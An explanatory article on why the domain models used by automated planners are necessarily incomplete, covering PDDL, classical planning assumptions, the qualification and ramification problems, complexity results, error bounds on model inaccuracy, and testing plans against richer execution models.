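# Why the models used in automated planning are always inaccurate, and how to test plans against what they leave out

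## What does a planner's model contain, and what does a valid plan promise?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a description of a situation, a list of available actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. *An Approach to Quantify Plans Robustness in Real-world Applications* (Percassi, Castellanos-Paez and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers have applied planners to urban traffic control, digital forensics, unmanned aircraft and pharmacokinetics. In each case the planner works only on a description of the domain, called the planning model (or, in much of the literature, the domain model), so its proofs about a plan apply only to that model.

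### States, actions and plans

Suppose a hospital robot has to carry a sample from A to C. It can drive through B, which takes two moves, or through D and E, which takes three. Every move takes 2 minutes. The sample is already in the robot's tray, so the planner only has to plan the driving.

The textbook *Automated Planning and Acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2016) builds a planning model out of state variables, which are attributes of the world that each take one of a fixed set of values. The robot's problem needs only one, the robot's location, which can be A, B, C, D or E. A state assigns a value to every variable, so this model has five states. Facts that never change, such as which places have a corridor between them, go in a separate list.

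Models grow quickly from there. The textbook's example has two robots, three loading docks, three containers and three piles. Its variables allow 1,019,215,872 combinations of values, but fewer than 750 of these describe a situation that could occur. The example still leaves out the roads, the robots' wheels and the colours of things, because no plan in it depends on them.

An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which assign new values to some of the variables. Ghallab and colleagues write γ(s, a) for the state that the model predicts when the agent performs action a in state s. If the preconditions do not hold in s, γ(s, a) is undefined. Otherwise, each variable that the action affects takes its new value, and every other variable keeps the value it had in s. In the model, therefore, driving from A to B changes the robot's location and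 nothing else in the hospital.

A planning problem consists of the states and actions, an initial state s₀, and a goal g, which is a set of conditions on the variables. In the robot example, the robot is at A in s₀, and g requires it to be at C. A plan is a finite sequence of actions, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions.

One common way to find a plan is to search forward from the initial state, always extending the partial plan that takes the least time. The robot can reach B or D from A in 2 minutes. It can then reach C from B, or E from D, for a total of 4 minutes either way. C satisfies the goal and no unfinished route is shorter, so the search returns A-B-C. The route to C through D and E would have taken 6 minutes.

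### The planning language PDDL

Planners need this information in a form that a program can read. According to ICAPS's *PDDL2.1*, a page from the organisers of the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling, the standard language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Drew McDermott developed the original version with the committee of the 1998 planning competition, and later versions added numbers and actions with durations. In PDDL the robot's only action looks like this:

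```
(:action move
  :parameters (?r - robot ?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?r ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?r ?to)
               (not (at ?r ?from))
               (increase (total-cost) 2)))
```

The first line names the action. The second declares three blanks, marked by question marks: a robot, a place to leave and a place to reach. The third line is the precondition, which requires the robot to be at the place it leaves and a corridor to connect the two places. The remaining lines are the effects. The robot is at the new place and no longer at the old one, and the running total rises by 2, which stands for the 2 minutes.

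The textbook represents the robot's location with a single variable that has five values. PDDL uses a separate true-or-false fact for each place, so the action has to delete the old location. Without the line that begins with "not", the robot would be in two places at once in the model after its first move.

The planner fills in the blanks itself. With one robot and five places, there are 25 ways to do so, but only 10 are moves between connected places, because there are five corridors and each can be used in both directions. A second file lists the task's objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. The language can express much more than this, but according to *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, a guide from the Australian National University, most planners accept only a basic subset of it or a small extension of that subset. The subset is named after STRIPS, an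 early planner, and the move action needs little beyond it.

### Executable plans and valid plans

Once the planner has produced a plan, an executor carries it out by turning each action into commands for motors and sensors and checking what has happened. Ghallab and colleagues therefore distinguish predicted states, which the planner computes from the model, from observed states, which the executor assembles from sensor readings. An observed state can also be wrong or out of date, because it contains what the system last measured. A disturbance is any difference between what happens during execution and what the planning model predicts.

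Whether a plan is executable or valid depends only on the predicted states, not on the executor. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) repeats the standard definitions. A plan is executable if, when the effects of its actions are applied in order from s₀, each action's preconditions hold in the state just before it. The resulting sequence of states is the plan's trace, and an executable plan has exactly one. A plan is valid if it is executable and the goal holds in the last state of its trace.

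For the robot at A, the single move to B is an executable plan but not a valid one, because it ends in the wrong place. A move to B followed by a move from E to C is not executable. Both A-B-C and A-D-E-C are valid, and the planner chooses A-B-C only because its cost is lower.

The difference between the two properties matters when the model's numbers are inaccurate. Percassi and colleagues describe a toy problem in which a car must drive along a straight road and stop near a target. Its two actions, accelerate and decelerate, have no preconditions, so any sequence of them is executable whatever the drag on the car. But a plan that works for one value of the drag may stop the car in the wrong place under another. A plan can therefore fail either because an action becomes impossible along the way or because all its actions are executed but don't achieve the goal.

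### The assumptions of classical planning

The robot's model belongs to classical planning, the simplest and oldest form of automated planning. Pryor and Collins's *Planning for Contingencies* names three "perfect knowledge" assumptions behind it, the first three in this list. The fourth is implicit in the definition of a state.

1. The planner has a complete and correct description of the initial state. In everyday terms, a driver setting out would already know whether Western Avenue is blocked.
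2. Actions are deterministic: performing an action in a state has exactly one possible outcome. An action for which the model allows several outcomes, without settling which will occur, is non-deterministic.
3. Nothing changes except through the agent's own actions. This excludes exogenous events, which are changes that the planning agent did not cause, such as somebody else borrowing the car and emptying its tank.
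4. There are no facts beyond those listed.

Ghallab and colleagues add that the sets of states and actions are finite, that actions do not overlap, and that the model has no explicit clock. A planner can add the robot's 2 minutes to a total, but nothing in the model happens at a particular time.

The fourth assumption covers two situations. In the first, the model's vocabulary can express a fact but the initial state does not list it, and PDDL by default treats the fact as false. If the line that connects B to C is missing, the planner treats the corridor as nonexistent and sends the robot the long way round, even though the robot could have used the corridor. In the second, the vocabulary cannot express the fact, so it is neither true nor false in the model. A model without a term for doors cannot represent a closed one, so the planner treats the corridor as passable and may send the robot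 along a route that it cannot use.

These assumptions let designers prove properties of their algorithms. Pryor and Collins acknowledge this, but add that the assumptions are realistic in few domains.

### What a proof about a plan covers

It is easy to run together the claims that a planner is sound, that a plan is valid and that the plan will work.

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid in the model it received. Forward search is sound because it adds an action only when the action's preconditions hold in the state it has reached, and it returns the plan only when the goal holds in the last state. Those are the two conditions for validity. Anyone can check whether a plan is valid in a given model by stepping through the plan, without trusting the planner that produced it. Whether the plan succeeds in the world depends on the actual building and the robot in it.

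A sound planner guarantees a valid plan, but concluding that the plan will succeed requires one more premise, which Ghallab and colleagues state exactly. There must be an interpretation that matches each state of the model with a situation in the environment and each action with an activity. Whenever the model allows an action a in a state s, carrying out the matching activity in the matching situation must produce the situation that corresponds to γ(s, a), the state the model predicts. If that holds, and the robot starts where the model puts it, then each move leads to the situation that matches the next predicted state, until the robot reaches the goal. The conclusion follows, but only if the premise is true of the real hospital. Ghallab and colleagues acknowledge that in practice designers cannot always meet this requirement in full, and they call a planning model "necessarily an imperfect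 approximation" of the agent and its environment.

Reasoning inside the model cannot supply the missing premise. Suppose two hospitals have the same corridors, but in the second a closed door blocks the way from B to C. The PDDL files above have no term for a door, so they are identical for both hospitals, and the planner returns the same plan, A-B-C, with the same proof of validity. The robot reaches C in the first hospital but does not get past B in the second. Whatever follows from the files alone must hold in both hospitals, so the robot's arrival does not follow from them.

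A richer language lets the proof cover more situations, but the proof still depends on the model. Cassandra, the planner that Pryor and Collins built, does not assume that outcomes are certain. It prepares branches for different contingencies, so its plans can contain instructions such as taking one street unless it is blocked. But its guarantee holds only if the designer has listed every source of uncertainty and every possible outcome of each. If the list leaves out the door, Cassandra's plan can fail there just as the simplest classical planner's can.

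People who deployed planners ran into this early. In 2005, the organisers of an ICAPS workshop wrote that recent experience strongly suggested a gap between how planners treat execution when they generate a plan and what happens when the plan is executed.

### A second model for testing

To find out about the closed door before the robot meets it, we need a description that includes the door. A test model serves this purpose. It is a separate and usually richer description of the world, and a simulator executes the finished plan in it. In *Exploration of the Robustness of Plans*, Fox, Howey and Long (2006) distinguish checking a plan against the domain model, which confirms that it is sound, from checking it against an execution model, which tests its robustness. In *Robustness Envelopes for Temporal Plans*, Cashmore, Cimatti and colleagues also separate the validity of a plan from the effect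 of discrepancies between the planning model and the execution environment, and they consider the second problem more important.

The test model must use the same action names as the planning model so that the simulator can run the plan, but it should not leave out the same things. If the two models were identical, every valid plan would pass every test, because a valid plan is by definition one that reaches the goal when executed in the planning model. A test is informative only where the models differ. The planner has no access to the test model, so the test shows how a plan made without information about the door performs when there is one. The test model is still a model, so a plan that passes has been shown to work only in that description of the hospital.

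For the hospital robot, the difference is due to one omitted characteristic, a feature of the real domain that affects the outcome but is absent from the planning model. The model contains the five places, the corridors and the 2-minute moves, but not a door between B and C. The planner therefore compares a 4-minute route with a 6-minute one and takes the shorter. In reality, the door is closed in 20% of runs and stays closed throughout those runs.

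## Why can no model of a real domain be complete?

The obvious repair to the hospital robot's model is to give the move action another precondition, that any door on the corridor is open, and to list the open doors in the initial state. The new model is better, but it is complete only if it meets Ghallab and colleagues' premise that every action it allows leads to the situation it predicts. When they call a planning model "necessarily" imperfect, they imply that such repairs never end.

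### The qualification problem

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, met this difficulty in the 1970s when he tried to write common-sense knowledge as sentences of logic. His example was crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken, and fit each other. A designer can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost useless, and somebody will still think of another. *Execution Monitoring* (Fritz, 2005), a survey of how agents detect that a plan has gone wrong, dates the qualification problem to 1977 and defines it as the impossibility of stating, and reasoning with, all the preconditions under which an action has its intended effects.

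Even if the designer stops the list early, reasoning about the conditions is a burden. Suppose each of five corridors has ten yes-or-no conditions, such as an open door, a dry floor and no bed parked in the way. These 50 conditions raise the number of possible states from 5 to 5 × 2⁵⁰, or about 5.6 quadrillion. A planner does not have to examine every state, but a person or a sensor has to supply all 50 values before each run. One wrong value can ruin a plan just as a missing condition can.

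McCarthy's answer was circumscription, a formal rule that lets a program assume the only obstacles are those that follow from its facts. The robot can then treat a corridor as passable unless its facts imply that the corridor is blocked. This makes short rules usable, but they can still be false. If the oars are missing and the program's facts don't imply it, the program still concludes that the boat will cross.

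### The ramification problem

Effects raise a similar difficulty, known as the ramification problem, which is how to represent what an action brings about indirectly. Variables that an action does not mention keep their values, so the designer doesn't have to write down that driving leaves the walls the same colour. But if the designer adds a variable for the sample's location and forgets to update it in the move action, the model will show the robot at C and the sample still at A at the end of the plan, even though the sample was in the tray the whole time.

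One fix is to write the sample's movement into the effects of driving. A more general fix is a rule that whatever is in the tray is where the robot is, which also covers blood bags and paper files. But trays tip and people take things out of them, and the list of such exceptions is as open-ended as McCarthy's list for the rowboat. Indirect effects also form chains, which the designer has to stop following somewhere. For example, driving drains the battery, a robot with a low battery slows down, and a slow robot holds up a bed behind it.

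### The closed-world assumption

PDDL treats unlisted facts as false, which is called the closed-world assumption. The assumption is sound when the list is complete. If a hospital's staff register contains every employee, anyone not on it does not work there. But lists of obstacles in a building are rarely complete.

Depending on how a precondition is worded, the assumption can make plans overcautious or make them fail. Suppose nobody has recorded whether the door between B and C is open. If the move action requires the fact "door open", the planner treats the door as closed and sends the robot on the 6-minute route, perhaps needlessly. If the action instead requires that the fact "door closed" be absent, the planner treats the corridor as passable, and the robot may get stuck at B. The two wordings would be equivalent if the list were complete.

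A designer can also drop the assumption and treat unlisted facts as unknown. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot planner that works along these lines. Its problem file contains only the objects the robot has observed. When a plan refers to an object missing from the file, the robot explores and the system rebuilds the file. This helps with facts the model can express, but a model without a term for doors cannot mark a door's state as unknown, so the robot has no reason to check it.

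### Events, measurements and change

Even a full list of conditions would describe only one moment, and a nurse may close the door while the robot is halfway to B. To predict this, the model would have to describe the nurse and whatever leads nurses to close doors. Every model has a boundary, and things outside it still affect things inside it. Fritz observes that most such exogenous events are irrelevant to the agent's task, but that designers cannot leave them all out because some matter in certain situations.

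A model is also limited by what can be measured. A camera at A shows the same picture whether the door between B and C is open or closed. Quantities have a milder form of this problem. In the toy problem of Percassi and colleagues, where a car stops depends on drag, which the designer can specify only as precisely as somebody has measured it. Nukapotula and colleagues list several such gaps for their own robot, including regions missing from its map, unreliable labels on what it sees, and pedestrians whose movements it can only track as they happen.

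Domains also change after the designer has finished the model, and the growing difference between model and domain is called model drift. Suppose building work slows the drive from A to B from 2 minutes to 5. The route through B now takes 7 minutes, while the route through D and E still takes 6. The planner still returns A-B-C because its input files have not changed. The robot can also cause drift itself, for example if staff start parking beds in the corridors it does not use. A designer can revise the model, but the revised model also becomes less accurate as the domain keeps changing.

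### How far "necessarily" reaches

These arguments do not prove a theorem about every domain. Logic alone shows that a finite description can fit two worlds that differ in something it does not mention, as the PDDL files fitted both hospitals, but not that the difference will ever matter to a plan. That conclusion requires the empirical premise that, in real domains, some of what a model leaves out affects what happens. Experience with rivers, roads and hospitals strongly supports this premise, but it is false in some domains.

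A model of chess can be complete because the rules define the game. A state consists of the positions of the pieces, whose turn it is, and a few facts about earlier moves, such as whether a king has already moved. The rules determine every legal move and its exact result. The opponent's next move is uncertain, but the list of possible replies is finite and complete. Sliding puzzles and many computer simulations can also be modeled completely. But if a robot arm plays chess on a wooden board, the rules are no longer a complete model, because they don't cover what happens when the arm drops a piece.

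An incomplete model can also be good enough for a given plan, if nothing it omits can change the outcome of that plan's actions. Suppose the door is the only relevant thing missing from the robot's model. A-D-E-C then succeeds in every run, whereas A-B-C succeeds in 80% of them. Both plans are valid in the model, but the omission harms only A-B-C.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that whether a model learned from experience is adequate depends on the question it has to answer. It cites MuZero, a program that plans successfully using a learned model that predicts rewards, values and promising actions without reconstructing what the program observes. But it also warns that a model can be sufficient for predicting rewards and still treat two situations as the same when they differ in which actions are safe. Success on one goal is therefore weak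 evidence that the model will be adequate for another.

It would help to know in advance which omissions matter. Fritz describes a 1972 method, developed for the robot Shakey, that identifies which facts in the planning model a plan depends on but cannot find facts the model omits. The system works backwards from the goal through the remaining actions and collects the facts that must hold now for those actions to succeed. The plan stays valid if any other fact in the model changes. When the hospital robot is at B with one move left, the collected facts are that the robot is at B and that a corridor connects B and C. The door is not among them because the model does not include it.

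### Mistakes that checking can remove

Many faults in planning models are designer mistakes rather than limits of description, such as misspelling a fact, forgetting to delete the robot's old location, or giving an action contradictory preconditions. A designer can find these by checking whether the model is consistent with itself or with what they already know about the domain. But if a model omits a door in a hospital that nobody has inspected, finding the omission requires new information from the hospital.

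An experiment by Nukapotula and colleagues shows that a fixable mistake in a model can make tasks unsolvable. They used 134 tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and deliberately gave the goals and the action model different vocabularies. One used HOT, CLEAN and COOL where the other used HEATED, WASHED and CHILLED. Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, solved all 59 tasks whose goal facts appeared in the action model. It solved none of the other 75, which required heating, cleaning or cooling something. Those tasks had no valid plan because no action in the model could produce those goal facts.

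A single call to a language model then produced a table that translated one vocabulary into the other. With the table, EvoPlan solved 98.5% of the tasks. The planner changed along with the vocabulary, so that comparison does not isolate the table's effect. But Fast Downward solved every task when the vocabularies matched and it was given the full initial state, so the mismatch is by far the most likely cause. The action model already contained the necessary knowledge about heating and washing, under other names.

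That mistake was easy to notice because the planner returned no plan. Mistakes are harder to notice when the model lists an effect that an action never has, because the planner then returns plans that look correct. Fritz points out that with such a model, Shakey's executor, which repeated steps that had not yet achieved their effects, could repeat the same step forever.

Correct vocabulary did not prevent every failure either. Nukapotula and colleagues also ran ten search missions with a simulated wheeled robot, which completed seven. Every plan the planner returned was valid, but in the three failed missions the navigation software gave up on between 4 and 10 driving goals because the robot could not carry out the plan from where it stood. The PDDL model had no facts about whether the robot could manoeuvre out of a given spot.

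### Models written by language models

If models are incomplete because people forget things, a program that has read or watched far more than any designer might do better. Ye, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *UniDomain*, using 12,393 video demonstrations of robots handling objects. For each video, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, compared successive key frames and wrote PDDL actions with preconditions and effects. A language model then revised the result.

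Each draft went through two checks. In the first, a language model wrote five test problems using only the draft's vocabulary of facts, and a planner had to solve at least three of them. In the second, another language model read the plan for the hardest solvable problem and looked for violations of common sense, such as picking up an object with something on top of it. If a draft failed, the system revised it and tried again, up to five times.

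Ye and colleagues found that 39% of the failed models lacked critical actions, 48% had syntax errors, 35% had logical conflicts within an action, and 26% had faulty test problems. Some models had more than one fault, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The check loop repaired all the failed models, for a reported success rate of 100%, compared with 28% for a single query without checking.

This is good evidence that checking removes mistakes, but it does not show that the repaired models were complete. A model counted as successful if it passed the two checks, and the test problems used only facts that the model already contained. If the vocabulary had no term for a closed lid, no test problem could include one. The common-sense check could catch such an omission only if the second language model detected it in one plan.

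The gap reappeared when the researchers combined 40 of the repaired models and used the result on 100 new tabletop and kitchen tasks. The system succeeded on 85. Of the 15 failures, eight came from misread scenes, five from actions or facts that the combined model lacked, and two from misunderstood goals. Some of the missing actions may have been in the thousands of models that the researchers did not select, so the five cases do not measure what the videos left out. On the other hand, the results exclude slips and dropped objects because a human operator stood in for the robot's motor control.

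### Models learned from images

Some planners use models that contain no written facts. A visual world model, for example, is a neural network that turns a camera image into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change after an action. Nobody has to choose which things the model describes, so there is no risk of a person forgetting to include a door. In *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, their own SALT and a version of the existing LeWM that they retrained. Both used the same kind of image encoder and the same planner. The planner tried hundreds of action sequences in the model, kept those predicted to end closest to an image of the goal, and refined them over 30 rounds. The robot then executed the whole chosen sequence before the planner received a new image.

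In a test where a simulated robot arm had to move a cube, LeWM failed in 52 of 150 episodes and SALT failed in 9 of the same 150. To sort the failures, Zhang and colleagues compared the remaining distance to the goal that each model predicted before execution with the distance it computed from an image of the result. They called a failure a mismatch if the second distance was more than five times the first. Of LeWM's 52 failures, 35 were mismatches, compared with 3 of SALT's 9. In those cases, the plan looked good in the model until it processed the image of the result.

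The measure is limited because both costs come from the model, not from the cube's physical position, and the planner computes them at different stages of its search. The researchers also chose the threshold of five by looking at some of LeWM's results. The remaining failures are in a way more worrying, because the new image did not make the predicted cost jump. LeWM had 17 of these and SALT had 6. They made up a larger share of failures for SALT, the better model, but its nine failures in total are too few to establish a pattern.

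A planner that looks several steps ahead feeds each prediction back into the model, so errors accumulate. Zhang and colleagues write the accumulated error after step t as

δₜ = Jₜδₜ₋₁ + rₜ + εₜ

Here εₜ is the error the model would make in this step from a correct starting point, and δₜ₋₁ is the error inherited from earlier steps. The matrix Jₜ describes how the model stretches or shrinks that inherited error, and rₜ corrects for the part that Jₜ does not capture. SALT's design makes rₜ zero and makes Jₜ depend only on the action.

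A model can therefore be less accurate than another at single steps but more accurate over a whole plan. For example, if errors are plain numbers rather than vectors and rₜ is ignored, a model that adds an error of 1 at each step and multiplies inherited error by 1.2 has an error of about 7.4 after five steps. A model that adds 1.5 but multiplies inherited error by 0.9 has an error of about 6.1. Across four test environments, SALT's single-step error was 1.48 to 2.19 times LeWM's, yet SALT succeeded in 92.7% of episodes on average, compared with 82.7% for LeWM. Lower accumulated error doesn't fully explain SALT's higher success rate, since the two models' accumulated errors on the cube task were similar over much of the range tested.

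The comparison shows that learned models mislead planners too, but it is weak evidence that models are necessarily incomplete. The cube is simulated, and the simulator's program describes the domain exactly. SALT also avoided most of LeWM's failures after learning from the same dataset, so better design could prevent them.

### Why more data leaves the gap

In a real building there is no such program to recover, and the designer has only recordings. Suppose a robot learns about the corridor between B and C from logged trips. If the door is closed in 20% of runs, the chance that ten independent trips never meet a closed door is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A much longer log will almost certainly include a closed door, but it can still miss rarer obstacles. An obstacle that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of being absent from a log of 1,000. If there are a hundred such obstacles, all independent,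 the log will miss about 37 of them on average. A learning program can fill in some of what is missing by generalising from similar cases. But the log is consistent both with a model that includes the unseen obstacle and with one that doesn't, so the program must rely on an assumption beyond the data to choose between them.

Recordings are also selective. Nukapotula and colleagues trained a system to learn limits on how a robot may move among people, but every drive in their data showed acceptable behaviour. They made bad examples by distorting the recordings, for instance by raising the speed or bringing the robot too close to somebody. The limits learned with these examples rejected 45.7% of the violations that were hardest to detect, while limits learned without them rejected none.

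They then withheld the bad examples one category at a time. For violations of personal space and clearance, the learned limits kept more than half of the improvement from the bad examples, because ordinary drives already contained much of the information. The limits kept 4% of the improvement for violations involving crowd density and 10% for those involving speed and turning. In those two categories, the improvement depended almost entirely on whether somebody had thought of the violation beforehand.

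The planner makes the remaining errors more harmful than you would expect from their number. Wang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. A planner compares many candidates and keeps the one with the best predicted result, which may look best because the model leaves out an obstacle.

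## Why do designers leave things out on purpose?

Designers leave out facts they know, such as a door they have walked through themselves, even though an omission can make a bad plan look like the best one. They do this because each added fact can slow the planner down, and somebody has to measure it and keep it up to date.

### How facts multiply states

A model with n yes-or-no facts has 2ⁿ possible states. Twenty facts give about a million states, and thirty give about a billion. A program that examines a million states per second needs about a second to examine them all with twenty facts, 18 minutes with thirty, nearly 13 days with forty, and almost 36 years with fifty.

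Some facts add much less work for the planner than this. Suppose the designer of the hospital robot's model adds ten doors and records which are open, but gives the robot no way to open or close them. The number of possible states rises from 5 to 5,120, but the robot can still reach at most five of them because the doors never change in the model. If the robot can open and close all ten doors, it may be able to reach all 5,120.

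Planners also skip most states by using heuristics, which are quick estimates of how far a state is from the goal. The counts above are therefore a worst case, and complexity theory describes how bad that worst case has to be.

### What the complexity results mean in practice

Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a classical planning problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer using memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, with no limit on time. "Complete" means the problem is among the hardest in the class, so a fast method for it would provide a fast method for all the others. Computer scientists generally assume that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

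Planning is difficult partly because even the shortest plan can be extremely long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Bylander describes a way to check that such a plan exists without storing it. The program tries each possible halfway state and checks whether a plan of half the length leads from the start to that state, and another from there to the goal. It then splits each half in the same way, reaching single moves after 20 rounds. It holds only about 20 states in memory at a time, though it may take an astronomical amount of time.

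Planning stays hard even when each action is short. Bylander showed that the problem remains PSPACE-complete when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. For actions with one of each, it is still unknown whether the problem is NP-complete, and so presumably easier, according to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026). The problem does get easier if no action ever makes a fact false. Each useful step then makes at least one more fact true, so the shortest plan has no more steps than the model has facts. But the hospital robot's model can't meet that condition, because every move makes the fact about the robot's old location false.

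These results mean that no known planner can guarantee a quick answer for every classical model, though a planner may still solve a particular model quickly. Bylander accepts heuristics that solve most instances as a valid approach, and planners like Fast Downward rely on them.

Uncertain outcomes make the worst case harder. If the model allows several outcomes for an action, a fixed sequence may no longer be enough, and the planner has to work out what to do in each state that might arise. Littman (1997), in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, proved that deciding whether a successful plan exists is then EXPTIME-complete. Working through a list of every state takes time exponential in the number of facts, and EXPTIME-completeness means that no method can avoid exponential growth on all such problems. Littman also found that the problem drops back to PSPACE-complete if the number of steps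 in the plan is limited to a fixed power of the input's length, so a designer whose robot runs short errands faces a milder worst case.

These results assume that the robot can see which state it is in. If it can't, the planner has to reason about sets of states that the robot might be in. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, notes that n facts give 2ⁿ states but 2 to the power of 2ⁿ such sets. Five facts give 32 states and about 4.3 billion sets. Rintanen proved that planning with partial observations is complete for 2-EXP, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. Including a door that the robot cannot see from A may therefore require much more computation than including one whose position it knows.

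Including numeric variables in a model can make planning impossible to automate fully. In *On the Compilability of Bounded Numeric Planning*, Gigante and Scala credit Malte Helmert with proving in 2002 that planning with unrestricted numeric variables is undecidable, which means no program can correctly answer, for every such model, whether a plan exists. A planner that tries all one-step plans, then all two-step plans, and so on will eventually find a plan if there is one, but it may search forever if there is none.

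Very small models can have this problem. In *Planning over Integers*, Gnad, Helmert and colleagues (2023) showed that two whole-number variables and one yes-or-no fact are enough to cause it, even when the language for conditions and effects is very limited. In *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable*, Helal and Lakemeyer (2025) then proved that without the yes-or-no fact, an algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists.

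The usual remedy is to limit the numbers. If a designer records the robot's battery as a whole percentage from 0 to 100, the battery has 101 possible values, and combining these with the five places gives at most 505 states. Gigante and Scala report that planning with bounded numbers is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning, but that classical problems are far easier to solve in practice. The complexity class is therefore a poor guide to how long a planner will take, and a designer has to time the planner on the actual model.

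A larger model sometimes makes planning faster. McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati (2017), in *Engineering Knowledge for Automated Planning*, cite several studies in which adding redundant constraints made planners faster. These constraints rule out useless search without changing what is possible. In their own work on urban traffic control, a more efficient encoding let the same planner handle problems it previously could not. A designer who wants speed should therefore try rewriting the model before cutting facts that affect the outcome.

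### What a fact costs the people who maintain the model

Someone has to supply every fact in a model, even one that adds no work for the planner. McCluskey and colleagues divide the work on a planning model into acquiring, checking and maintaining it. In the traffic project, a single problem file contained hundreds of statements about road links, junctions, traffic flows and signals. Somebody has to correct those statements when the roads change.

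The research proposal *Machine Learning and Adaptation of Domain Models to Support Real Time Planning*, written around 2011, called this work a long-standing limit on the use of general-purpose planners. According to the proposal, every application at the time relied on teams of engineers to write and check the model. Writing a model now takes much less work because language models can draft it, but Ye and colleagues found that these drafts still need checking.

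Checking also gets harder as the model grows. McCluskey and colleagues point out that model checking, which tests a model by examining every state it can reach, is not feasible for large planning models. It also starts from one fixed initial state, whereas a planning model has to work for many.

Probabilities also require data. Suppose the designer watches the door between B and C on 100 runs and finds it closed on 20 of them. The usual 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. Halving the margin takes 400 runs. If the designer also wants a separate rate for each of the 168 hours in a week, 100 runs for each comes to 16,800 runs, and the hospital may have changed its routines by the time they are finished.

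### Accuracy and adequacy

Designers need more specific terms than "incomplete" for what is wrong with a simplified model. McCluskey and colleagues distinguish accuracy from adequacy. A model is accurate if every statement in it is true when its terms are matched with the things they stand for. Adequacy applies to the language the designer writes the model in, which is adequate if it can express the requirements in enough detail for the model to yield the right plans.

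If the hospital requires the sample to arrive within 8 minutes, a language without numbers or time is inadequate, however carefully the designer writes the model. Leaving out the colour of the walls makes no statement in the model false, but leaving out the door means that the statement "driving from B to C puts the robot at C" is false on some runs.

They call a model complete for a given problem if the plans that solve the problem in the model are exactly the plans that are acceptable in the application. A complete model can still be inaccurate. Suppose the robot's designer adds a one-way corridor from E to a basement that doesn't exist. The model has no way back from the basement, so no plan that reaches C can include the corridor.

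These definitions have a weakness as a guide to what to leave out. McCluskey and colleagues compare the model with the application's written requirements, not with the building. If the requirements omit doors, the hospital robot's model can count as accurate without them.

### How much a small error can cost

To judge a simplification, a designer needs to know how much it can change a plan's predicted chance of success. Suppose a model gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action, and these probabilities are slightly wrong. For a given state and action, the total variation distance is the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability for any set of next states. If the model predicts that a move always succeeds, but it actually fails once in 1,000 attempts, the distance is 0.001.

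Let e be the largest such distance in any state, and let the plan have H steps. Suppose we run the plan in both the model and the world, starting from the same state. Two distributions at a distance of at most e overlap in at least 1 − e of their probability, so we can link the random draws to make both runs enter the same next state with probability at least 1 − e. While the runs are in the same state, the plan prescribes the same action in both, and the argument applies again. The runs therefore pass through the same states for all H steps with probability at least (1 − e)ᴴ.

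Runs that stay together either both reach the goal or both miss it. Only runs that separate can make the model's success probability differ from the true one, so

|true chance − predicted chance| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ ≤ He

The last step holds because the chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their chances. For e = 0.001 and H = 100, He is 0.1, so if the model predicts a 95% chance of success, the true chance is at least 85%. The middle expression gives a slightly tighter limit of about 0.095.

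Suppose that each of the 100 steps carries an independent 1% risk of failure that the model omits. The model predicts certain success, but the true chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Here e is 0.01 and He is 1, which is uninformative as a limit because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The middle expression gives 63 percentage points, which is exactly the model's error. The same 1% error per step would hardly matter in a two-step plan.

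The bound requires the model's error to be at most e in every state. An average error of 0.001 is not enough, because the planner may choose a route through the few states where the model is badly wrong. The hospital robot's model, for example, is right about the move from A to B but off by 0.2 for the move from B to C. If earlier events in a run affect later ones, as when a door stays closed, e has to cover the error after every possible history.

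The same bound limits how much can be lost by using the model to choose between plans. If the model's estimate for each plan is off by at most He, the estimate for the selected plan can be too high by He and the estimate for the best plan too low by He. The selected plan is therefore at most 2He worse than the best one, which is up to 20 percentage points with the numbers above. If one plan's estimate exceeds all the others by more than 2He, that plan is certain to be the best.

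### A planner that ignored probabilities

In 2004, the first international competition for probabilistic planners unexpectedly showed how much a planner can ignore. Each planner sent one action at a time to the organisers' server, which simulated the problem and returned the resulting state. Planners had up to 30 attempts at each problem, and the organisers counted how many reached the goal. Most entrants used methods built to reason about probabilities. The winner, FF-Replan, used a classical planner called FF, which did not.

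Before planning, FF-Replan (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) kept only the most probable outcome of each action, which turned the problem into a classical one. FF found a plan for that problem, and FF-Replan executed it until the server returned a state that the plan had not predicted. It then computed a new plan from that state with the same simplified model.

This worked well where a failed action did little harm. In the competition's versions of Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, a failed action never made the goal unreachable, so FF-Replan could plan again. It failed on most attempts at problems where one bad outcome could make the goal unreachable, such as those with exploding blocks, where the model it planned with left out the explosions.

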